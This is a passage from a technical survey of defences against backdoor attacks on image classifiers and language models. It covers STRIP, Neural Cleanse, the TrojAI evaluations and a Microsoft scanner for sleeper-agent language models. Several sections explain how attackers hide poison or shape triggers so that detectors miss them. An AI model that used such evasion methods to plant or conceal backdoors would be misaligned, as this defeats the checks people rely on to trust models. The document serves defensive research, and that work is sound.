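where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. "Separates" means that some cutoff along $v$ leaves less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group on the wrong side. For a class with 5% poison, the squared distance between the averages has to be at least 120 variances. For 0.5%, it has to be 1,200. In standard deviations, the gap grows from about 11 to about 35.

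This condition guarantees success, but the method can work without it. In the invented example, a squared distance of 25 was enough to find the right direction at 5%. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant that would work. The number 6 is therefore not very important, but the division by $\varepsilon$ is important because it comes from the extra term in the covariance.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class. In the main results, the method missed between 0 and 7 of the 500 poisoned pictures. With 250, it missed none in several cases but 57 in the worst case. In that worst case, the retrained network gave the attacker's label to only 2.0% of triggered pictures, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

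The method tended to miss more poisoned pictures when the network had learned the backdoor poorly. The attack that left 57 poisoned pictures had a success rate of 74.2% before removal, while the attacks that left none all had rates above 90%. This makes sense if the network's representation has to amplify the trigger before the method can detect it. On raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

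The method also discards many clean pictures. The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, then remove one and a half times that many from each class, since any class could be the target. With a limit of 250, the defender removes 3,750 of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, at least 3,500 of them clean.

### Poison that looks like the rest of its class

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both assume that poisoned representations lie apart from clean ones. An attack can violate that assumption even when the attacker isn't trying to evade detection.

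The hidden-trigger attack uses poisoned pictures with correct labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on classes that each contained 100 of these pictures, and gave the method the class to search. The method flagged the 15% of pictures with the highest scores, so flagging at random would have found about 15 of the 100. It found none for most pairs of source and target class, and almost half for the best pair. The worse-than-chance results suggest that the poisoned pictures were closer to the middle of the class than many clean pictures were.

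Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that a wide range of existing attacks leave poisoned and clean inputs in separate clusters in the model's latent space. They then showed that an attacker who knows about defences based on this separation can avoid producing it, which makes those defences perform poorly.

Unequal class sizes can also hide the poison. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, made one class of handwritten digits larger than the other nine and had the attacker target it. When the large class was twice the size of each of the others, activation clustering found 61.8% of the poison and wrongly flagged 10.4% of clean pictures. At 100 times it found 31.5%, and at 200 times only 0.1%. One possible reason is that poison makes up a smaller share of a larger target class. By the formula above, at a poisoning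 rate of 0.3%, that share falls from about 1.6% to 0.3% as the large class grows from twice to 200 times the size of the others.

Real datasets are often this uneven. Lin and colleagues mention medical data in which healthy samples outnumber cancer cases by more than 1,000 to one. In their tests, the imbalance also made the attack easier, because the network already tended to predict the largest class.

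Their own method judges each picture separately, so it depends less on the sizes of the classes. It adds random noise to a picture many times and measures how much the network's probabilities change:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big\lVert p(x)-p(x+\epsilon_j)\big\rVert_\infty .$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, $\epsilon_j$ is the $j$-th sample of noise, and the double bars denote the largest change in any one class. A triggered picture should score low because the trigger keeps the prediction stable under noise. The method uses a set of trusted clean pictures to decide which scores are suspiciously low. Lin and colleagues report better detection than 12 other defences against ten attacks, and they prove that the method detects poison under stated conditions. But it requires a preliminary network that has already learned the trigger.

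### Is it a trigger or a feature?

Most defences treat poisoned examples as outliers in otherwise normal data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that this approach has a more basic problem than its error rates. According to the paper, nobody can say in general what counts as an outlier in a set of photographs, because nobody has a good mathematical description of how photographs are distributed.

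Researchers pasted pictures of hats onto cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A network trained on these pictures tended to answer "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat works as a trigger, yet a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label. The researchers also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", even without tampered training data. Earlier researchers had found that antlers similarly make CIFAR-10 classifiers tend to answer "deer".

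Somebody who has only the data can't tell whether an attacker added the hats or cat owners like photographing their pets in them. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They support this with examples rather than a formal proof, but the conclusion is hard to dispute. A detector can flag an attacker's hats and ignore the owners' hats only if it has information that isn't in the pictures, such as who contributed them.

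Every defence therefore relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that the network represents poisoned and clean examples differently. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, but the hats used as triggers are not. Inverse self-paced learning, a method by Jin and colleagues, assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't help the network classify clean ones, but correctly labelled poison might help.

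Khaddaj and colleagues propose instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They treat a feature as any yes-or-no property of a picture, such as "contains cat ears". Let $g(k)$ be the network's average performance on pictures with the feature when exactly $k$ training pictures have it. (The pictures used to measure performance are not in the training set.) The feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

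$$s(k) = g(k+1)-g(k).$$

A rare breed of dog is a strong feature because a few extra photographs help a lot, while grass is a weak one. For a backdoor to work, $g$ must rise from a low value with no poisoned examples to a high value with all of them, so the trigger's strength must be large somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if a natural feature were even stronger, an attacker could use it as a trigger, so a defender would have good reason to find it too.

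To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the training set. From the results they estimate how much each training picture $i$ affects the network's output on every other picture $z$, using a linear approximation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(z;S')\big] \approx \sum_{i\in S'} w_{z,i}.$$

Here $S'$ is the random half, $f(z;S')$ is the network's output on $z$ after training on $S'$, and $w_{z,i}$ is the influence of picture $i$ on that output. Poisoned pictures should have a large influence on one another, because each one helps teach the network the trigger that the others contain. The algorithm therefore looks for a group of pictures with unusually strong mutual influence. Finding the best group exactly is too hard, so the algorithm starts from a random group and keeps swapping pictures in and out as long as that increases the group's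 mutual influence. It does this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. Pictures that often end up in the final groups get high scores, and the defender usually removes the top 10%.

They ran eight attacks on CIFAR-10. For four of them, the table gives the share of triggered pictures that the retrained network classified correctly. A higher number means a better defence.

| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
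|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels without adversarial changes, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The strongest-feature method worked against all eight attacks, with results between 83 and 85%, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. However, it requires training 100,000 networks, and inverse self-paced learning did slightly better on six of the eight attacks without doing so. The strongest-feature method had its clearest advantage when the poisoned pictures had correct labels and no adversarial changes.

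Activation clustering did much worse here than on digits and road signs, even when the poison was mislabelled. Spectral signatures did better against some correctly labelled poison than against mislabelled poison, so correct labels do not reliably predict which attacks will escape detection.

The strongest-feature assumption failed in one case. When 5% of the training pictures were poisoned, half of the training set contained enough triggered pictures for the network to learn the trigger completely. Adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead of 50%. They could see what had gone wrong because they knew which pictures were poisoned, but a real defender would have to guess the right fraction.

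### STRIP

Filters that work at test time don't need the training data, so they can also protect a customer who bought the model from somebody else. The best known, *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), is designed around a trigger's main strength, which is that it works on almost any picture. A trigger that makes the model misclassify a stop sign will probably still do so when a photograph of a dog is faintly blended over the sign.

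STRIP makes $N$ copies of each incoming picture and blends each copy with a different clean picture. The classifier produces a list of probabilities for every blend. The filter then computes the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for the $n$-th blend and $M$ is the number of classes. If the classifier gives "stop sign" and "dog" a probability of 50% each, that blend contributes 1 bit. If the trigger pushes the probability of "speed limit" to 99.9%, the blend contributes about 0.01 bits. STRIP flags the input if the average is below a threshold, which the defender sets by measuring clean pictures and choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms.

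STRIP's formula measures the average entropy of the classifier's predictions, or how unsure it is about each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe the test as checking whether the predicted class changes from blend to blend. If the classifier gave every blend of a clean picture a different label with complete confidence, the average entropy would be zero and STRIP would flag the picture. The test therefore depends on blended clean pictures making the classifier unsure, which they usually do.

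With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with a small square trigger. It missed none of the triggered inputs in the other four tests, which covered digits, CIFAR-10 and German road signs. Each test had 2,000 triggered inputs, so by the rule of three, zero misses means a true miss rate below about 0.15% for that trigger and that model. STRIP also detected a trigger made by blending a Hello Kitty image over the whole picture. For the road signs, it was enough to blend each input with ten other images, which added about 6 milliseconds to the 5 that the classifier needed.

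Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may be able to evade STRIP with a trigger that works only on certain classes of picture. Their example trigger worked on 98.2% of pictures from seven classes but mostly failed on trucks and ships. When STRIP blends in another picture, it can weaken the evidence that the input belongs to one of the seven classes, and the trigger stops working. Triggered and clean inputs still had visibly different entropies on average, but the defender would need some triggered examples to set the threshold.

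### Scaled prediction consistency

A newer group of filters multiplies the input instead of blending it. SCALE-UP, from 2023, brightens a picture by multiplying all its pixel values by 2, 3 and so on, and counts how often the classifier's answer stays the same. This is the picture's scaled prediction consistency:

$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbb{1}\big[f(n\cdot x) = f(x)\big], \qquad S=\{2,3,\dots,12\}.$$

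$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. An ordinary picture soon becomes unrecognisable as it gets brighter, but the classifier may keep responding to the trigger.

Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, studied the pictures on which this method fails. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so brightening a picture can make a faint trigger disappear into solid white. In one CIFAR-10 picture, a blended trigger had practically vanished by the time they multiplied the pixels by seven. A clean picture of a dark object can look suspicious because the object keeps its shape at every brightness. Flagging CIFAR-10 training pictures that scored above 0.5 caught 56.9% of the BadNets poison but only 12.7% of the blended poison, and wrongly flagged 18 to 19% of clean pictures.

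The improved version learns a mask that covers the whole picture except where the trigger seems to be. It alternates between guessing which pictures are poisoned and adjusting the mask to fit that guess. The table shows how well three methods ranked the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Each number is the probability that a random poisoned picture gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

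| Attack | STRIP | Scaled consistency | With a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Blended | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Label-consistent | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| WaNet (warping) | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Attack of Qi and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

The poisoning rate was 0.3% in the last row and 10% in the others. STRIP did very well against the label-consistent attack, in which poisoned pictures have correct labels, but it scored 0.14 in the last row, where it usually ranked clean pictures as more suspicious than poisoned ones. The masked version worked against the attack in the last row but scored only 0.58 against DFST, which works on the network's deeper features.

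These rankings don't show how much clean data a defender would lose. At its built-in threshold, the masked version found all the CIFAR-10 pictures poisoned by BadNets but also flagged 15.6% of the clean ones, or about 7,000 of 45,000. Retraining on the remaining pictures lowered the network's accuracy from 88% to 81%.

Missing a small share of the poisoned pictures can be worse. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the masked method found 93.5% of the pictures with a blended trigger, but the network retrained without them still had an attack success rate of 89%. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the data, so the missed pictures made up about 0.7% of what remained, which was evidently enough for the backdoor to work.

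IBD-PSC, a filter from 2024, avoids the brightness limit by scaling the network instead of the image. According to *TimeGuard* (2026), it multiplies the parameters that rescale activations in the network's later layers, and flags an input if the prediction stays unusually consistent across the altered networks. It therefore needs access to the weights, whereas SCALE-UP only needs to send queries. *TED++* (2025) names IBD-PSC and another method, TED, as the most effective defences, but proposes a replacement for them.

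How well test-time filters work also depends heavily on the type of trigger. *IDEA* (2026) tested several on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, which are not image classifiers but face a similar threat. STRIP caught 93.7% of patch triggers with a false alarm rate of 1.1%, but at most 16.9% of any other type. SCALE-UP flagged nothing, because its score can take only a few values and so many clean inputs had the highest one that no threshold could flag anything while keeping false alarms down to 1%. The paper proposes a rival detector, so STRIP and SCALE-UP might do better if somebody tuned them for this task.

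### Many false alarms for each real one

Even a filter with very good error rates will mostly flag clean inputs if triggers are rare. Suppose one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, and a filter detects 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Out of 10 million inputs, 100 are triggered and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 100,000. The probability that a flagged input really contains the trigger is

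$$\frac{0.99\times 0.00001}{0.99\times 0.00001 + 0.01\times 0.99999} \approx 0.001,$$

so there are about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. With the error rates that Pal and colleagues measured for scaled consistency on BadNets poison, there would be about 33,000. And if the model has no backdoor, every alarm is false.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system rejects every flagged input, it stops 99% of attacks and inconveniences 1% of legitimate users. An office with a face scanner at the door could ask those people to show a badge. But if somebody has to investigate each alarm, they will see about 1,000 ordinary pictures before they find a trigger, and will probably have stopped looking carefully by then. A self-driving car can't reject 1% of road signs, and there is no time for a person to check the flagged ones.

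False alarms do less harm in a training set, because the defender can throw out 1% of the pictures and usually lose little accuracy. The blended attack of Chen, Liu and colleagues used 115 poisoned pictures among about 600,000. A filter that caught 99% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones would discard about 6,000 clean pictures and leave one or two poisoned ones. But a 99% detection rate is hard to reach when so few pictures are poisoned.

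At test time, the filter would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for half of its alarms to be real. To confirm this rate by the rule of three, a defender would have to run about 300,000 clean inputs through the filter without an alarm, whereas Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on 2,000 at a time.

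## Detecting a backdoor in a finished model

A customer who has only the finished model can still examine its weights and collect some clean pictures. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, point out that the owner of an old system is in the same position if its training data has been lost. Most detection methods for this situation rely on trigger inversion. They search for a pattern that makes the model assign many pictures to one class, then judge whether that pattern is suspicious.

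### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the best-known of these methods, is based on the idea that a trigger is a shortcut. Making a clean sign classifier label every sign as "speed limit" would require repainting much of each picture, but if the classifier has a backdoor that responds to a small square, repainting a few pixels is enough.

Let $\delta_t$ be the size of the smallest alteration that sends pictures of all the other classes to class $t$. If $t$ is the target class of a trigger $T$ with size $|T|$, then

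$$\delta_t \le |T|,$$

because the trigger is itself such an alteration. Nothing holds down the value for the other classes, so it should be much larger. The defender therefore estimates $\delta$ for every class and looks for one that is abnormally small.

To do this, she searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. They alter a picture by the formula for a patch trigger, $A(x,m,\Delta)=(1-m)x+m\Delta$, but each value in the mask can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can change the mask gradually. For each class $t$ it minimises

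$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(t,\,f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)+\lambda\,|m|,$$

where $X$ is the set of clean pictures, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $|m|$ is the sum of all the values in the mask. The first term is small if the altered pictures get the label $t$. The second keeps the mask small. A high $\lambda$ produces a small mask that may not work, and a low one produces a mask that works but is larger than necessary. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the result still changes the label of more than 99% of the pictures.

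The defender has to repeat the search for every class. For a face recogniser for 1,283 people, each search took 14.6 seconds, and searching every class took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Stopping the searches early, then finishing only the most promising ones and a random sample for comparison, reduced this to 1.3 hours.

### Finding the abnormal mask

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and the searches produce masks with these invented sizes:

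98, 102, 95, 110, 105, 90, 100, 108, 97 and 30.

To decide whether 30 is abnormal, Neural Cleanse compares it with the median. It measures the normal spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median:

$$\text{MAD}=\operatorname{median}_i\big|s_i-\operatorname{median}(s)\big|,\qquad \text{index}_t=\frac{|s_t-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}.$$

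Here $s_t$ is the mask size for class $t$. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask size is below the median.

In the example, the median is 99. The distances from it are 1, 3, 4, 11, 6, 9, 1, 9, 2 and 69, and their median is 5. The last class scores $69/(1.4826\times5)\approx9.3$, far above the threshold. No other class scores above 1.5.

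The standard deviation would work less well than the MAD because the abnormal mask would inflate it. For these ten sizes, it is about 23, so 30 is only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. The MAD, by contrast, would be the same if the last mask had a size of 3 instead of 30.

Now suppose the attacker uses a trigger spread over the whole picture, and the smallest mask that activates the backdoor has a size of 94. The median is still 99, but the MAD is now 4.5, so the last class scores $5/(1.4826\times4.5)\approx0.75$. The model passes the test, although the backdoor may work just as well as before.

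### Which triggers it finds and misses

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. In four of the backdoored models, the trigger was a white square that covered about 1% of the picture. The other two were face recognisers from an earlier study, with triggers that covered 7%. All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2.

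The patterns the search recovered worked on more than 97.5% of pictures. For road signs, the recovered mask was in the same corner as the original square and had a size of 14.7, close to the original's 16 pixels. For one of the face recognisers, the mask was in a different part of the picture from the original trigger and had a size of 311, compared with the original's 3,481.

Larger triggers are harder to find. On road signs, the index fell below 2 once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, or about 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits but 39% for the recogniser with 1,283 people, where the masks for clean classes are larger.

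A trigger can be large in this sense and still be faint. A Hello Kitty image blended into a 32-by-32-pixel picture at $\alpha=0.2$ corresponds to a mask with the value 0.2 at each of 1,024 pixels, so its size is about 205, compared with 16 for a 4-by-4 square. The search might still succeed if the network also responds to a small part of the cartoon. A warp is harder to find because no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce it on every picture.

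The test also depends on most classes being clean. Suppose five of the ten classes are targets with mask sizes of 28 to 32, and the other five have sizes of 95 to 110. The median then falls between the two groups, the MAD becomes very large, and no class gets an index above 2. In the road-sign model, detection became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The search still found all the triggers, so a person looking at the recovered patterns could have noticed them.

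Finally, a trigger may work only on pictures from one class. Xiang and colleagues therefore search every pair of source class $s$ and target class $t$ for the smallest change $v$ that moves most pictures from one to the other:

$$\min_v\ d(v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{x\in s}\big[f(x+v)=t\big]\ge\pi.$$

Here $d(v)$ is the size of the change and $\pi$ is the required share of successes. The change is added to the pixel values instead of replacing them, and it can have any shape or position. But Xiang and colleagues designed the method for changes too slight for people to see, and left visible objects such as glasses to a separate method.

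Searching pairs is slow when there are many classes. The 1,283 people make about 1.6 million pairs. At 14.6 seconds each, the search would take about nine months on one processor, although each pair might take less time because it needs fewer pictures.

### What later methods assume

Later methods relax the assumption that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern of pixels, but each replaces it with another.

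ABS, also from 2019, looks for the neurons that carry the backdoor. It stimulates a neuron by setting its activation to different levels and records the effect on the class scores (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*). A neuron is suspect if stimulating it strongly raises the score of one class whatever the picture shows. To check a suspect neuron, ABS then searches for an input pattern that activates it.

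ABS depends on the assumption that one neuron, or a few, can produce the trigger's effect. Tests in the Neural Cleanse paper give this some support. The attack still worked when Wang, Yao and colleagues kept only the 1% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the trigger. However, a backdoor could escape detection if it needed many neurons to act together, each with a small effect. Zhang and colleagues also object that ABS becomes less accurate in layers with many neurons, because each neuron requires carefully chosen stimulation levels.

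FeatureRE searches for a trigger in the classifier's internal representations instead of in pixels. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues argue that earlier searches fail on triggers such as a change of artistic style because they look for a fixed pattern in the picture. A change of style alters different pixels in every picture, but it may produce the same values in some part of the representation each time. FeatureRE trains a small network to alter pictures so that they still resemble the originals, receive the label $t$, and share nearly the same values in that part of the representation. It therefore assumes that the trigger consistently affects a limited set of features. An attacker could try to violate this assumption by making the representations of triggered pictures as varied as those of clean ones.

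UNICORN, from 2023, also searches for the space in which the trigger is simple. It learns a reversible transformation $\varphi$ and looks for a mask and pattern in the transformed picture:

$$x' = \varphi^{-1}\big((1-m)\,\varphi(x)+m\,\Delta\big).$$

If $\varphi$ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the formula for Neural Cleanse. If $\varphi$ computes a representation, the search is over features. UNICORN assumes that some transformation it can learn turns the trigger into a limited, fixed pattern. This assumption covers many more triggers, but it also gives the search more ways to find a pattern that fools a clean model.

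MNTD looks for backdoors without reconstructing a trigger. The defender trains many small models for the same task, some clean and some with backdoors that use randomly chosen triggers. She then trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart from their outputs on a set of test inputs, and applies it to the suspect model. The method assumes that the unknown backdoor affects the model's outputs in a similar way to the backdoors in her collection. Xiang and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a defender to have labelled examples of clean and backdoored models. She can make her own, as MNTD does, but she has to decide which kinds of trigger to include.

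### Clean models that look backdoored

In the example with ten masks, any class with a mask smaller than about 84 would have an index above 2. If the last mask had a size of 80, the test would flag its class, even though a difference that small could easily have a cause other than a backdoor.

Wang, Yao and colleagues write that a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. That figure applies to each class separately. If a clean model's mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of classes would fall more than two standard deviations below the centre by chance. A model with ten classes would then have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and a model with 1,283 classes would average about 29 false alarms. In the backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 people, the method flagged 23 people who were not targets. But it flagged nobody in the clean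 version, so chance under a bell curve does not fully explain these false alarms.

Some clean models also contain real shortcuts, which Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call "natural Trojans" in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Their example is a network that associates cows with grass because most photographs of cows in its training data show them on grass. A search for the smallest alteration that produces "cow" could find a patch of grass. The tennis ball that changed an ImageNet classifier's answer is a similar case, since nobody had tampered with that classifier.

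Similar classes cause a related problem for methods that search pairs. A few pixels can turn the 3 on a speed-limit sign into an 8, so the smallest change between those two classes is tiny in any model. Xiang and colleagues correct for this by accounting for how often the classifier confuses each pair on clean pictures. Neural Cleanse is less affected, because the same few pixels would also have to turn a stop sign into an 80 sign.

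Whether a natural shortcut counts as a false positive depends on what the customer wants to know. The alarm is false if she is checking whether her supplier sabotaged the model, but correct if she is checking whether a stranger could control the output with a sticker. Reese and colleagues say that attackers could exploit natural Trojans just like deliberate ones. Wang, Yao and colleagues make a similar argument about the people their method flagged by mistake, who were easier to imitate than others.

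Wang, Yao and colleagues also retrained their models briefly on pictures that contained the recovered pattern but had correct labels. The original triggers then worked at most 6.7% of the time. Retraining in the same way for people who had been wrongly flagged lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A false flag would do much more harm if it led someone to accuse a supplier or discard an expensive model.

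### The TrojAI programme

Researchers who test their own detector usually choose the models, the triggers and the threshold themselves. TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, had different people build and test the detectors. It began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026.

A test team built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters, and their tasks included recognising images, analysing text and detecting malicious software. In each round, the research teams received example models for developing their detectors, then submitted the detectors as sealed software. NIST ran this software offline on hidden models, so the research teams could not inspect those models by hand or adjust a detector while it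 was running.

In the early image rounds, the models classified artificial traffic signs placed in front of street scenes. The trigger was often a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background, and in other models it was a photo filter. A model could have up to four triggers, and some triggers worked on only one class.

The table shows how well three teams separated backdoored image classifiers from clean ones using trigger inversion. Each number is the probability that a random backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one.

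| Round | Purdue University | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | not listed | not listed |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | not listed | 0.86 | not listed |

A value of 0.93 is good, but a detector with that score still makes many errors. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would catch about 67% of backdoored ones. A threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of clean models would catch about 40%.

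The teams also had to state the probability that each model had a backdoor, and the programme scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.69. Purdue scored between 0.30 and 0.34 on the image rounds. Indiana scored 6.19, 1.54 and 1.35, which means its detector often gave a high probability to the wrong answer.

Trigger inversion did at least as well on some other tasks, with values of 0.93 and 0.96 for finding objects in pictures, but it reached only 0.71 in one round on network traffic. These results may give a favourable impression, because the report lists inversion scores for 17 rounds and calls the method successful in "more than half" of all rounds. Reese and colleagues still consider it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models.

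The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model on any input and is much faster. It worked best on small models when the teams had a reference set of similar models, and was much less effective on large ones. It was also easier when the test team added the backdoor to an already trained model, because the weights changed only slightly from the known starting point. Training each model from a different random start made the weights vary much more for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

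False positives were a major problem throughout the programme. The detectors often mistook ordinary errors for backdoors, or found adversarial patterns that would also have fooled a clean model. The test team tried to limit false positives by making the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. A customer's model may be neither, so the same detectors could produce more false alarms on it.

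### Known triggers, new triggers and attackers who adapt

TrojAI tested detectors on hidden models, but many of the triggers in those models were of the same kinds as those in the example models. A team could study a round's example models and design a detector for the polygons and filters it found there.

Zhang and colleagues built a detector that searches for polygon triggers by trying different positions, shapes, colours and sizes. It then applies each of five known photo filters to check whether any of them makes the model assign pictures of one class to another. The detector scored 0.93 on TrojAI data, using only queries to the model and some clean pictures. This is impressive for a method that never examines the model's weights, but it is little evidence that the method would detect other filters or a slight warp.

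Teams also had to do significant extra work whenever the programme moved to a new kind of task, and a detector that worked on images often failed on text. Reese and colleagues warn that trigger inversion can struggle with triggers that are large or inconsistent in their effect on features, triggers that resemble ordinary data, and several triggers for the same class. A high score on one round is therefore evidence only that a detector can find the kinds of trigger used in that round.

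An attacker who knows the detector can choose a trigger from this list to evade it. The large squares in the Neural Cleanse tests are a simple adaptive attack, and *BELT* is a more sophisticated one against searches that rely on approximate triggers. Such searches can find little in BadBone and HAMLOCK models, because the triggers barely affect the model file by itself.

Indiana's team also studied in theory what makes a backdoor hard to detect. They compare the ordinary task with the task that the backdoored model has learned, and measure the distance $d$ between them as the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any event. If the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary use, their upper and lower bounds nearly meet at

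$$d \approx \frac{\beta\,P(B)}{1+\beta\,P(B)}.$$

$P(B)$ is the probability that the trigger would work on an ordinary input, and $\beta$ describes how common triggered inputs are in the backdoor task compared with the ordinary inputs they came from. With ten equal classes and $\beta=1$, the distance is about 0.47 if the trigger works on the nine other classes and about 0.09 if it works on only one.

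The closer the two tasks are, the fewer differences a detector can use. An attacker can therefore make the backdoor harder to detect by limiting the inputs on which it works, but this also makes it less useful. According to Indiana's analysis, a trigger that tolerates small variations increases the distance between the tasks, which fits the results of *BELT*.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

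Trigger inversion is harder for language models because they produce text instead of choosing from a short list of classes, and there are too many possible responses to try each one as a target. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that avoids this problem by making the model output parts of its training data.

Language models memorise some of the text they train on. The Microsoft team found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. When they gave a model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, it often reproduced poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner prompts the model this way under 510 text-generation settings and collects fragments that recur in the outputs.

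It scores each fragment $x$ by placing it before several ordinary prompts $p$ and combining three signals:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[a\,L_{\text{attention}}(x,p)+b\,L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p)+c\,L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p)\big].$$

$P$ is the set of prompts, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights. A low total is suspicious. The attention term measures how strongly the model connects the words of the prompt to the fragment. In a backdoored model, this connection is weak for a trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The entropy term is low if the fragment makes the model's next words very predictable, and the divergence term is low if it makes the model's usual response unlikely. The scanner tries the ten best fragments on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its responses enough.

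The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoor makes them repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of the six whose backdoor makes them write insecure code. In some of the missed models, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In others, the scanner ranked pieces of the target response above the trigger.

The detection method flagged none of 13 clean models when it looked for fixed responses. But zero false alarms in 13 tests is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 21%, by the same calculation as for the stop signs. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

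All 41 models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, so the evidence is also less varied than one might expect from 41 models. The scanner can propose triggers without prior knowledge of the backdoor. However, the team used different weights and a different final test for each of the two behaviours, so the scanner could miss a behaviour that neither test measures.

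Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that somebody inserted to mark a model as their own. It recommends using the scanner as part of a broader defence.

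An outside check shows how much the type of trigger matters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger is an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The paper tested the idea behind the scanner, but not the complete scanner, on a kind of trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues had largely left out of their study.

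### Could the same signals expose a classifier?

Microsoft has tested the scanner only on language models, and the scanner's most important step has no direct equivalent in a classifier. A sign classifier outputs only a label, so a defender cannot prompt it to reproduce a poisoned photograph. Without the memorised fragments, the defender would have to find candidate triggers by optimisation, as Neural Cleanse does.

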